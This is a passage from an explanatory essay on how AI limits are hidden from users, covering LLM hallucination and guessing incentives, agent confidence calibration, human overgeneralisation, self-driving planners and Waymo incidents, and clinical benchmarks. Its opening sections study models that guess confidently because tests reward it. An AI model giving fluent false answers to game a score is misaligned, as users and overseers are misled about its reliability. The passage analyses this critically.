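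In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. Anyone who saw all three answers would know there was a problem, but a user normally sees only one.

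Confabulation, also called hallucination, occurs when a model makes a false statement fluently and with no sign of doubt. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that a model lacks the knowledge to support and that change arbitrarily when the question is repeated. Kalai and colleagues describe a clear case in an earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked a DeepSeek model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

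### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace confabulation to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. They compare writing a true statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is true. A language model can do the second job too, if we count a statement as "judged true" whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. When half the statements it judges are true and half are false,

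rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudgements − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* is the number of acceptable responses to a question, *E* is the number of plausible false ones, and *δ* measures miscalibration and is usually small after this stage. For a birthday, *V* is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and *E* is 364, so *V*/*E* is about half a percent. A model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore give false birthdays nearly 20% of the time, or more.

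Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot reliably judge one that was not in its training data. Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear only once in the training data to estimate the share missing from it. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns, and they rarely get capital cities wrong, because those names appear often. More training text adds more facts, but many of them will also appear only once.

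This result applies to a model fresh from its first stage of training. In the second stage, developers train the model to be useful, and they could teach it to decline questions it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field grades models discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing right on each of 1,000 questions, guessing earns about 100 points and produces about 900 false statements, while answering "I don't know" every time earns nothing.

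A penalty for wrong answers changes when a guess is worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and the chance of being right is *p*, a guess scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score, 10% chance | Average score, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
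| 0 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining to answer. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the model should decline even when it is 80% likely to be right. The right penalty depends on the use, since an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in each test question, so that a model can adjust to it as students do in an exam.

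"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10. An admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some false claims gets 5 or 6.

The incentive is real, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, and they blame public leaderboards for much of the problem, though developers decide what to reward in their own training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists other causes, including training on human ratings that favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. Kalai and colleagues also concede that stated penalties are difficult to use in practice, because people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be.

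### Whether a model can tell that it is guessing

A better grading scheme would help only if models have some information about their own limits. A comparison of two small OpenAI models suggests that they do. Both were tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly every question, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Accuracy alone would rank o4-mini higher, even though it gave almost four times as many false answers.

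Kalai and colleagues then told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty. GPT-5-mini stopped declining almost entirely. It answered another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 points, to 21.8%. This implies that it was right on about one in eleven of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. It had evidently been declining questions it was less likely to get right, but it was still too willing to guess, since more than half of the answers it had chosen to give were wrong.

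The same researchers tested four larger models from 2025 with a simple check. The model answers a question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The check is meant to catch confabulated answers, which are arbitrary and so often differ between attempts. The table gives percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong and missing answers were calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so they may be off by about a point.

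| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with check | Wrong with check | No answer with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed a third to two-thirds of the wrong answers, but also some right ones. It can't catch a mistake that the model makes the same way twice. That may be why it helped Claude Opus 4.5 least, since that model already declined a third of the questions. When the researchers stated the penalties, the models generally declined more often as the penalties rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

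These questions are deliberately hard, and a model with web search would do much better on them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that some models come close to 100% on SimpleQA. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, though, because a guess can still raise a model's score whenever the search finds nothing.

Newer models don't all decline to answer more often. Live in the Future, a weak secondary source, reports that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored about 57% on a test of factual knowledge, with "hallucination rates" of 86%, 50% and 36%. These rates can't be shares of all questions, because GPT-5.5's two figures add up to more than 100%. They probably measure how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't get right. If so, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all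 questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on about 15%, although both got about the same share right.

The clearest evidence that models can recognise the limits of their knowledge comes from invented cases. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up species names, with a prompt that let them answer "NA" for a species they didn't know. Overall, the models answered "NA" 66% of the time. GPT-5 nano rejected 99.5% of the names and GPT-5 rejected 97.5%, but a small Llama model rejected only 8%. Invented names, which match nothing in the training data, are probably easier to recognise as unfamiliar than real species that appear there only once or twice.

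OpenAI points out that a small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is. Breadth can therefore make limits harder to detect, because a broad model has partial knowledge of many subjects. Being small isn't enough, however, since the best and worst performers on the species test were both small models.

### Confidence that does not separate good cases from bad

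An operator needs a confidence score from the system to know when to step in, and that score can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. For example, a well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well the scores separate successes from failures. A tester measures it by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the fraction of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. Perfect separation gives 1, and scores unrelated to the outcome give 0.5.

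The Brier score combines the two by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. In their study of agents, Rabanser and colleagues subtract both the Brier score and calibration error from 1 so that higher is better. They calculate calibration error by grouping tasks with similar confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its success rate.

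Two hypothetical agents each succeed on 80 of 100 tasks. Agent A reports 80% confidence every time. Agent B reports 60% on each task it gets right and 50% on each it gets wrong.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score (subtracted from 1) | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a supervisor decide when to step in. A supervisor with time to check 20 tasks would have to choose them at random, and would find about 4 of the 20 failures. Agent B's scores are badly calibrated, but a supervisor who checks its 20 least confident tasks will find every failure. A still gets a slightly better Brier score. This matters for reading the Princeton results because the study uses the Brier score as its overall measure of predictability.

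On Princeton's tracker, calibration scores for the 15 agents range from 0.36 to 0.93, and recent models score noticeably better than early ones. Discrimination scores range only from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, is tied for the lowest discrimination score, 0.54, which is barely better than chance. The agent with the best calibration and discrimination ranks fourth or fifth in accuracy, at 74.6%.

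The agents' confidence scores add little to their overall success rates. An agent that always reported its overall success rate, *p*, as its confidence would have a Brier score of 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) on this scale, where higher is better. For the most accurate agent that is 0.84, but its actual score was 0.81. By the same calculation, at most three of the 15 agents did better than they would have by always reporting their success rate. An agent wouldn't know that rate in advance, but its operator could estimate it from past work.

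Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination has generally improved on the airline customer-service tasks, but on the open-ended GAIA tasks it hasn't improved noticeably and has worsened in some of the newest models. Each strong agent fails only a few of the 26 airline tasks, so the airline scores are based on a small number of failures. The researchers also asked agents for their confidence only after they had finished, so even a good confidence score would come too late to stop a wrong refund, unless the operator holds the payment until someone has seen the score.

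The stagnation may be partly a side effect of progress. As agents improve, the mistakes they could have spotted are likely to disappear first, leaving those that look like successes to the agents. If so, a better agent would need less supervision overall but would give its supervisor less help in finding the remaining errors.

### What people infer from one good answer

Without a useful warning from the system, users rely on their own sense of where it works. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form that sense by asking them how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showing them how it had answered a different question, and asking again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

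For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. A correct answer about a TV sitcom, for example, has no obvious bearing on arithmetic. When people did revise their estimates, they did so in regular ways, and a language model trained on the data could predict fairly well which answers would lead to a revision. Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's estimates.

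People sometimes wrongly inferred from a model's success on one task that it would succeed on another. After seeing Meta's Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity correctly, they became more confident that it could do a short sum, which it got wrong. The model also tracked who was playing which position in a football match, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. It answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly but couldn't pick out the clearly immoral act from two short descriptions.

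A more capable model can serve its users worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second does at least as well on every question. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem will probably trust it with all of mathematics. If she asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of its answers will be wrong, while the user of the first model, who sticks to arithmetic, gets no wrong answers.

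They looked for this effect in eight models by estimating how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 had the best match, 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a user would rely on a model only if at least 99% confident in it, GPT-4 had the worst match, 0.379. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the other models scored between 0.381 and 0.392 and the expectations came from a model of human judgement, not from people judging each system directly. All eight models are now old, and people may have since learned what to expect.

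In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices an AI would make in decision problems. Their predictions were much closer to other people's choices than to the AI's. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls the inference from one narrow success to broad competence a fallacy of composition. Its example is a system that gets credit for general diagnostic skill because it detects pneumonia on chest scans.

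People also make the opposite mistake. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. This error wastes the tool but doesn't put anyone at risk in the same way. The article also cites a 2026 finding that unreliable AI advice can make people three times less accurate and twice as confident. That is more worrying for handover, since a confident person sees no reason to take over.

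### Are the limits better hidden than before?

Defenders of general-purpose AI can point out that older automation, such as MCAS, often had no means of detecting its own errors. Experiments on SimpleQA and the invented species show that a language model can decline to answer, adjust to stated stakes and compare its own answers. Even an agent with discrimination of 0.75 gives its operator some warning of error, whereas a rule-based program can apply the wrong rule without any warning.

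One argument that general-purpose AI remains brittle is that nothing about a chatbot marks any subject as outside its range. Its fluency also removes a cue people use to judge each other, since someone who doesn't know a subject usually hesitates or gets the vocabulary wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that errors are hardest to detect when the model sounds confident or the user lacks expertise. Users often ask because they lack that expertise. An agent may also act on an error in later steps before anyone reads it. A confabulated answer may be different when the question is asked again, so a single test can miss it.

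Both arguments are sound because they concern different halves of the definition. General-purpose AI has more information about its own limits than rule-based automation had, but its users see fewer signs of them. Handover depends more on what users can see, so hidden boundaries are probably worse in general-purpose AI as most people now use it, through a single fluent answer. An operator can narrow the difference by running a question twice, rewarding the model for declining, or holding back actions until someone has checked them. These measures work best for short factual questions. Operators have much less information to use in long open-ended tasks, where the most accurate agent's confidence is barely better than chance at identifying its failures.

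## Driving software and rare events

Driving allows the closest comparison of rule-based and learned software on a single task. Engineers have written driving software as explicit rules, trained it on recordings of human drivers, and combined the two approaches, and researchers have tested all three kinds on the same simulated streets. Companies have also put such software on public roads, and regulators receive reports of some of its failures.

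### What 100 million miles can miss

The long tail consists of events that are each rare but together common. Most drivers will never meet a mattress in the fast lane or a cyclist falling off in front of them, but sooner or later they meet something similar. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has tried to measure how much of driving involves such events. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran automatic filters over 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, looking for things like animals on the road or uniformed people directing traffic. The filters picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total.

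Companies often cite their total mileage. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. Such totals are good evidence about ordinary driving but weak evidence about rare events. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare event, each happening on average once in 100 million miles. The chance that a fleet has not yet met a particular kind after *M* million miles is e^(−*M*/100).

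| Miles driven | Kinds of event not yet met |
|---|---|
| 6.4 million | 938 |
| 100 million | 368 |
| 300 million | 50 |

Suppose also that engineers perfectly fix each problem the first time it appears. After 100 million miles, the fleet would still meet an unfamiliar kind of event about every 270,000 miles. For a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day, that is about once a day. These figures are invented, and real driving would include events far rarer than these.

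### Rules, learned planners and mixtures

In a modular driving stack, perception software finds the vehicles, people and lane markings around the car, prediction software estimates where everything will go, and planning software chooses a path. Perception usually relies on learning, so the argument about rules mostly concerns the planner. In a rule-based planner, engineers write conditions such as "brake when an object is straight ahead". According to *Spatial Intelligence of a Self-driving Car and Rule-Based Decision Making* (2023), a practical advantage of this approach is that when the car misbehaves, an engineer can name the rule that did or didn't work as expected and explain why.

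An end-to-end stack trains one system to turn camera images directly into a path. Xu and colleagues say this design is simpler and needs fewer human labels for the intermediate steps. But nobody can point to the line of code behind a bad decision. Many systems are hybrids in which, for example, a learned planner proposes paths and a set of rules rejects dangerous ones.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test lasts 15 simulated seconds. The planner receives a detailed map and the exact positions of everything nearby, so perception errors play no part. In a closed-loop test, the planner's decisions move the car, and each new decision starts from the car's new position. The planner earns up to 100 points for progress, comfort,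 obeying the speed limit and staying clear of collisions, and causing a crash usually reduces the score to zero. In an open-loop test, the planner only predicts the path that the human driver took.

The simplest competitor was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old for following the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = *a* × (1 − (*v*/*v*₀)ᵏ − (*m*/*s*)²)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *m* the safety margin. Engineers choose the maximum acceleration *a* and the exponent *k* by hand. On an empty road at low speed, both subtracted terms are close to zero, so the car speeds up. When the gap shrinks to the safety margin, the last term reaches 1 and the car starts to slow. In closed-loop tests with traffic that reacted to the car, this formula scored 77, while the best learned planner scored 72.

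Dauner and colleagues then extended the formula into a planner called PDM-Closed, which scored 92. It applies the formula at five target speeds and three positions across the lane, which gives 15 candidate paths. It simulates each one for four seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps a constant speed, and picks the path with the best score. If it expects a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard.

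A hybrid planner won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams, but its learned part had no effect on the driving. The learned part adjusted only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's steering controller ignored. The adjustment doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84. When the researchers let the learned part adjust the whole plan, the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

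The learned planners had mostly trained by imitating human drivers, which is probably why they predicted well but drove poorly. In one scene, a learned planner drifted a little, then had to plan from a position the human driver had never been in. Its error kept growing until the car left the road.

The result is weaker evidence for rules than it looks. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and its internal scoring closely resembles the benchmark's. The surrounding cars in the reactive test also follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which makes them unrealistically passive. Dauner and colleagues note that they did not test unfamiliar towns or new kinds of scene.

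### Scenes that the recordings leave out

PDM-Closed, a planner that can't change lanes, scored 92, so the test cannot have contained many unusual situations. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) checked the 51 scenes on which it had scored below 60. Twenty were simulator failures, and in eight more the simulated traffic behaved in unrealistically dangerous ways.

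They therefore built a harder test, interPlan, by altering recorded scenes. They added traffic cones, parked cars, crashed vehicles and pedestrians who step out as the car approaches, and changed some destinations so that the car had to change lanes in traffic. The test has 80 scenes of eight kinds, ten of each kind. None of the planners trained on the altered scenes. The last two columns of the table cover only the 30 lane-change scenes.

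| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenes | interPlan | Reached the required lane | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 | 0 | 100 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77 | 31 | 0 | 100 |
| The same, with lane changes | Rules | 75 | 31 | 52 | 80 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 | 33 | 93 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 | 40 | 43 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 | 30 | 87 |
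| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 | 17 | 67 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 | 30 | 47 |

Every planner did far worse on interPlan, though the rule-based ones stayed ahead. The two that only follow a lane never crashed in the lane-change scenes, but they never reached the required lane either. Several of the learned planners failed by hitting something or leaving the road. Rules versus learning doesn't fully explain the difference, because the rule-based planner that could change lanes also had collisions, and a planner that attempts more has more ways to crash.

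Rule-based driving software doesn't always stop for pedestrians. In one scene with jaywalkers, PDM-Closed steered around them at high speed instead of waiting. It also reacted to some pedestrians too late to avoid them, because it looks only two seconds ahead when choosing its speed. It did worse in these scenes than the older formula it was built on.

Learned planners have improved since 2023. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on ordinary scenes with reactive traffic of 93.8 for GIGAFLOW, a closed-source learned planner, and 92.12 for PDM-Closed. GIGAFLOW learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), so the earlier weakness may have come more from imitation than from learning itself.

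The results on rare scenes are less clear. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that PDM-Closed scored 69.64 on interPlan, against 61.82 for the best learned planner, and led by 45.93 to 40.70 on a separate long-tail version. Learned planners won on a third version, and by a wide margin on Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenes, where the paper's own planner scored 80.05 with non-reactive traffic and PDM-Closed scored 65.08. But Test14-hard was built by picking scenes that PDM-Closed had handled badly, which tilts that comparison against it. Hallgarten and colleagues also reported a much lower interPlan score for PDM-Closed, 42, so only comparisons within one study mean much.

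Le Large and colleagues combined the two approaches instead. In their system, PDM-Closed and a learned planner each propose a path at every step. A shared check rejects any path expected to cause a collision within two seconds, and a scoring function chooses between the remaining paths. If both paths fail the check, the car makes an emergency stop. Each planner alone caused 25 collisions in 1,118 ordinary scenes, and the combination caused 16. Without any retraining, the combination scored 54.10 on interPlan, compared with 44.05 for the learned planner and 41.23 for PDM-Closed. Part of the gain comes from choosing between the planners at each step, which can help only because they do badly in partly different situations.

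### What language models add

Crashed vehicles are difficult for a self-driving car's planner to handle. The training recordings may contain no example of two vehicles touching, neither about to move, and a rule to wait behind stopped traffic will leave the self-driving car waiting indefinitely. Anyone with general knowledge understands at once that the vehicles have collided and that the car should go around them. This example applies Lenat's argument for common sense to traffic.

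Hallgarten and colleagues tested Llama models and GPT-3.5 as driving planners. When a model wrote the car's path directly, it produced little more than a straight line, and the best version scored 22 on interPlan. In a narrower role, the model read a description of the scene once a second and picked one of five behaviours, such as merging left or overtaking an obstacle, and PDM-Closed worked out the movements. With the smallest model, this raised PDM-Closed's score from 42 to 53 overall, and from 0 to 20 on accident scenes. But collision avoidance in the lane-change scenes fell from 100 to 87, and the two larger models did worse overall. The combined system often switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until it got stuck.

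Newer systems use vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Xu and colleagues released 4,021 clips of rare events from Waymo's logs as a test for end-to-end systems. Human raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10 for a critical moment in each clip. A system's planned path gets the score of the rated path it matches, with a deduction for a loose match and a minimum of 4.

The top entry, a vision-language model called Poutine, scored 7.99. Two others based on the same family of models scored 7.74 and 7.56. Two systems without language ability that generate paths by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, scored 7.72 and 7.78, and a lightweight network scored 7.54. Language ability evidently doesn't guarantee a higher score. However, Xu and colleagues found that extra training data from other sources clearly helped some vision-language models and barely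 helped the diffusion models. They suspect that written reasoning lets a model transfer abstract driving knowledge from one dataset to another.

This test is open-loop, so it grades a plan without measuring what happens when a car follows it. Dauner and colleagues found that planners that did well on open-loop tests tended to drive badly. Using several human-rated paths partly avoids this problem, because a system need not copy the original driver's path. But a good score still doesn't show that the system would recover from its own small errors.

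### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a person before they go. Waymo acknowledged that the outage caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog, and that slow replies added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that cars froze in the middle of rides, and videos showed several stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended the service and had its cars park until it could return them to their depots in waves.

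The remote staff answer questions from the software and don't normally steer the cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An invented example shows how such an arrangement can fail. Twenty people who each need a minute per question can answer 20 questions a minute. At 10 questions a minute, hardly any cars wait. At 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute, and after an hour 300 cars are waiting about 15 minutes each. Woods calls this saturation. Each car behaves cautiously by stopping to ask, so its own performance declines gently, but the fleet's declines abruptly.

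Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". I think he is right, but the design of the software contributed. Because the cars shared software that requested help in the same situations, they relied on the same remote staff at dark junctions, unlike human drivers. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who treat each car as a separate case may struggle to clear such a jam. Remote help also depends on a working connection, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut disrupted mobile networks.

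Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but partly by removing human checks that the company had added out of caution in its early days.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began stopping or slowing for such buses and then driving on. Waymo explained the cause in a filing to the federal road-safety regulator, published as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

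The cars already had a feature for staying out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would move on to clear the way. Getting out of a bus's way is sensible in general, just as MYCIN's tetracycline was a sensible drug for cholera bacteria. The fault also illustrates a weakness of mileage that the earlier calculation left out, since miles driven with the July software are weak evidence about a fault introduced in August.

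Waymo's monitoring picked up a rising number of these events, and engineers identified the fault in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected cars. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. No campaign could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly, but the cars had also all acquired the fault from a single update, which would not happen with human drivers.

The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 in total by late January and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Some of the Atlanta cases may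 predate the August release, so that release may not explain them all.

One incident in Austin, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the National Transportation Safety Board's finding that a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent remote staff the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" A person in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, one of six vehicles to pass the bus. The software had flagged the right uncertainty, but the human check meant to make the system safer failed.

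On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports, from the regulator's filing, that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. That shows the fix was incomplete, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and nearly a year has passed since. If there were 40 incidents in the two months and 60 in the following twelve, most would fall after the fix even though the monthly rate had dropped from 20 to 5. The filing doesn't include the total, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates. Waymo told reporters it had received no citations since March.

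### Failing gently, or failing elsewhere

Tesla appears to have moved further than Waymo toward a fully learned system. Version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which reached customers widely in early 2024, replaced most of the hand-written driving code with neural networks trained on video. The driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The death happened in 2023, before version 12, so it is not evidence against the newer design. In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation after reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane while the system was driving. These are ordinary situations governed by basic traffic rules, and a conventional program would have an explicit instruction for each.

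The simulations allow a more controlled test of how gently performance declines. Nie and colleagues trained simulated drivers to cause trouble, for example by boxing the car in, and tested seven planners against them. PDM-Closed lost the least, falling from 65.45 to 64.20. The learned planners lost between 2.7 and 4.2 points, but they started higher, and Nie and colleagues' planner still scored 74.53 against the disruptive drivers. Those drivers had trained against one of the learned planners, which probably explains why that planner lost the most.

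On this evidence, learned planners don't fail more gently than rule-based ones. They handle some scenes that rule-based planners can't, but they fail in others that are harder to list in advance. Anyone who reads PDM-Closed's code can see that it will never change lanes, but nobody could have worked out from Urban Driver's code that it would reach the required lane in some scenes and crash in many others. Deployed cars fail relatively gently mostly because the planner is backed by a check for imminent collisions, an emergency stop and a person to ask.

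The developers' strongest argument is their cars' safety record. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* repeats the company's claim that its cars have 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer serious ones. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact. Waymo estimated with its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company also says its cars safely pass through thousands of school-bus encounters a week. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo has noted that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. Since there are vastly more human drivers than Waymo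 cars, that comparison needs a rate per encounter to mean much.

Critics reply that averages hide failures that affect a whole fleet at once. Missy Cummings, a longtime automation researcher at George Mason University, argued after the power cut that regulators should set rules for how robotaxi companies use remote operators. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to stop running during school pick-up and drop-off times. For them, a low citywide crash rate is little comfort if every car outside the school has the same fault.

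A lower crash rate also depends on more than the software. Waymo's record reflects its remote staff, its choice of streets, and its decision to take cars off the road in bad conditions, as it did in San Francisco, which removes some of the hardest miles from the total. Tesla's published figures for miles between crashes don't count the crashes that alert drivers prevented, so they make the software look safer than it would be alone. These records are a fair guide to the safety of the whole service as it runs now. To judge the software, a regulator would also need to know how many times cars ask for help per thousand miles, how long they wait, and how often the answer is wrong.

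## Clinical language models beyond the textbook case

Language models do very well on medical exams. *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* reports that GPT-5 scored 95.6% on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions. But the writer of an exam question has already done part of a doctor's job by picking out the facts that matter and including the right answer among the choices. Real patients leave things out, and some have a disease that no one has considered.

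Researchers have removed these conveniences one at a time, and the step at which a model's performance drops gives some idea of the cause. The model may lack the medical knowledge, handle the question format poorly, or lose information during a conversation.

### Removing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, which left 68 questions. Six models answered both versions, prompted to reason step by step.

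| Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

Accuracy fell least for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The article's text gives different drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, but the figures here match its counts of correct answers.

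Bedi and colleagues argued that a model which actually reasoned through the medicine would score the same on both versions, because the patient had not changed. I think this claims too much. The original version only requires a model to find the best option on the list, while the altered one requires it to rule out every remaining option, which is harder for people too. A student who vaguely remembers that a drug suits a condition can pick it out of four options, but may not be confident enough to reject the other three when it is missing. The study had no human comparison, so we don't know how far doctors' scores would have fallen.

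The drop persists in later models, though it is smaller. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) made a similar change to questions from MedQA and to difficult real cases published in the medical journal JAMA. They tested 17 models, two from OpenAI.

| Percentage correct | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, right answer listed | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| MedQA, "None of the Above" in its place | 51.0 | 65.0 |
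| JAMA cases, right answer listed | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| JAMA cases, "None of the Above" in its place | 29.8 | 50.7 |

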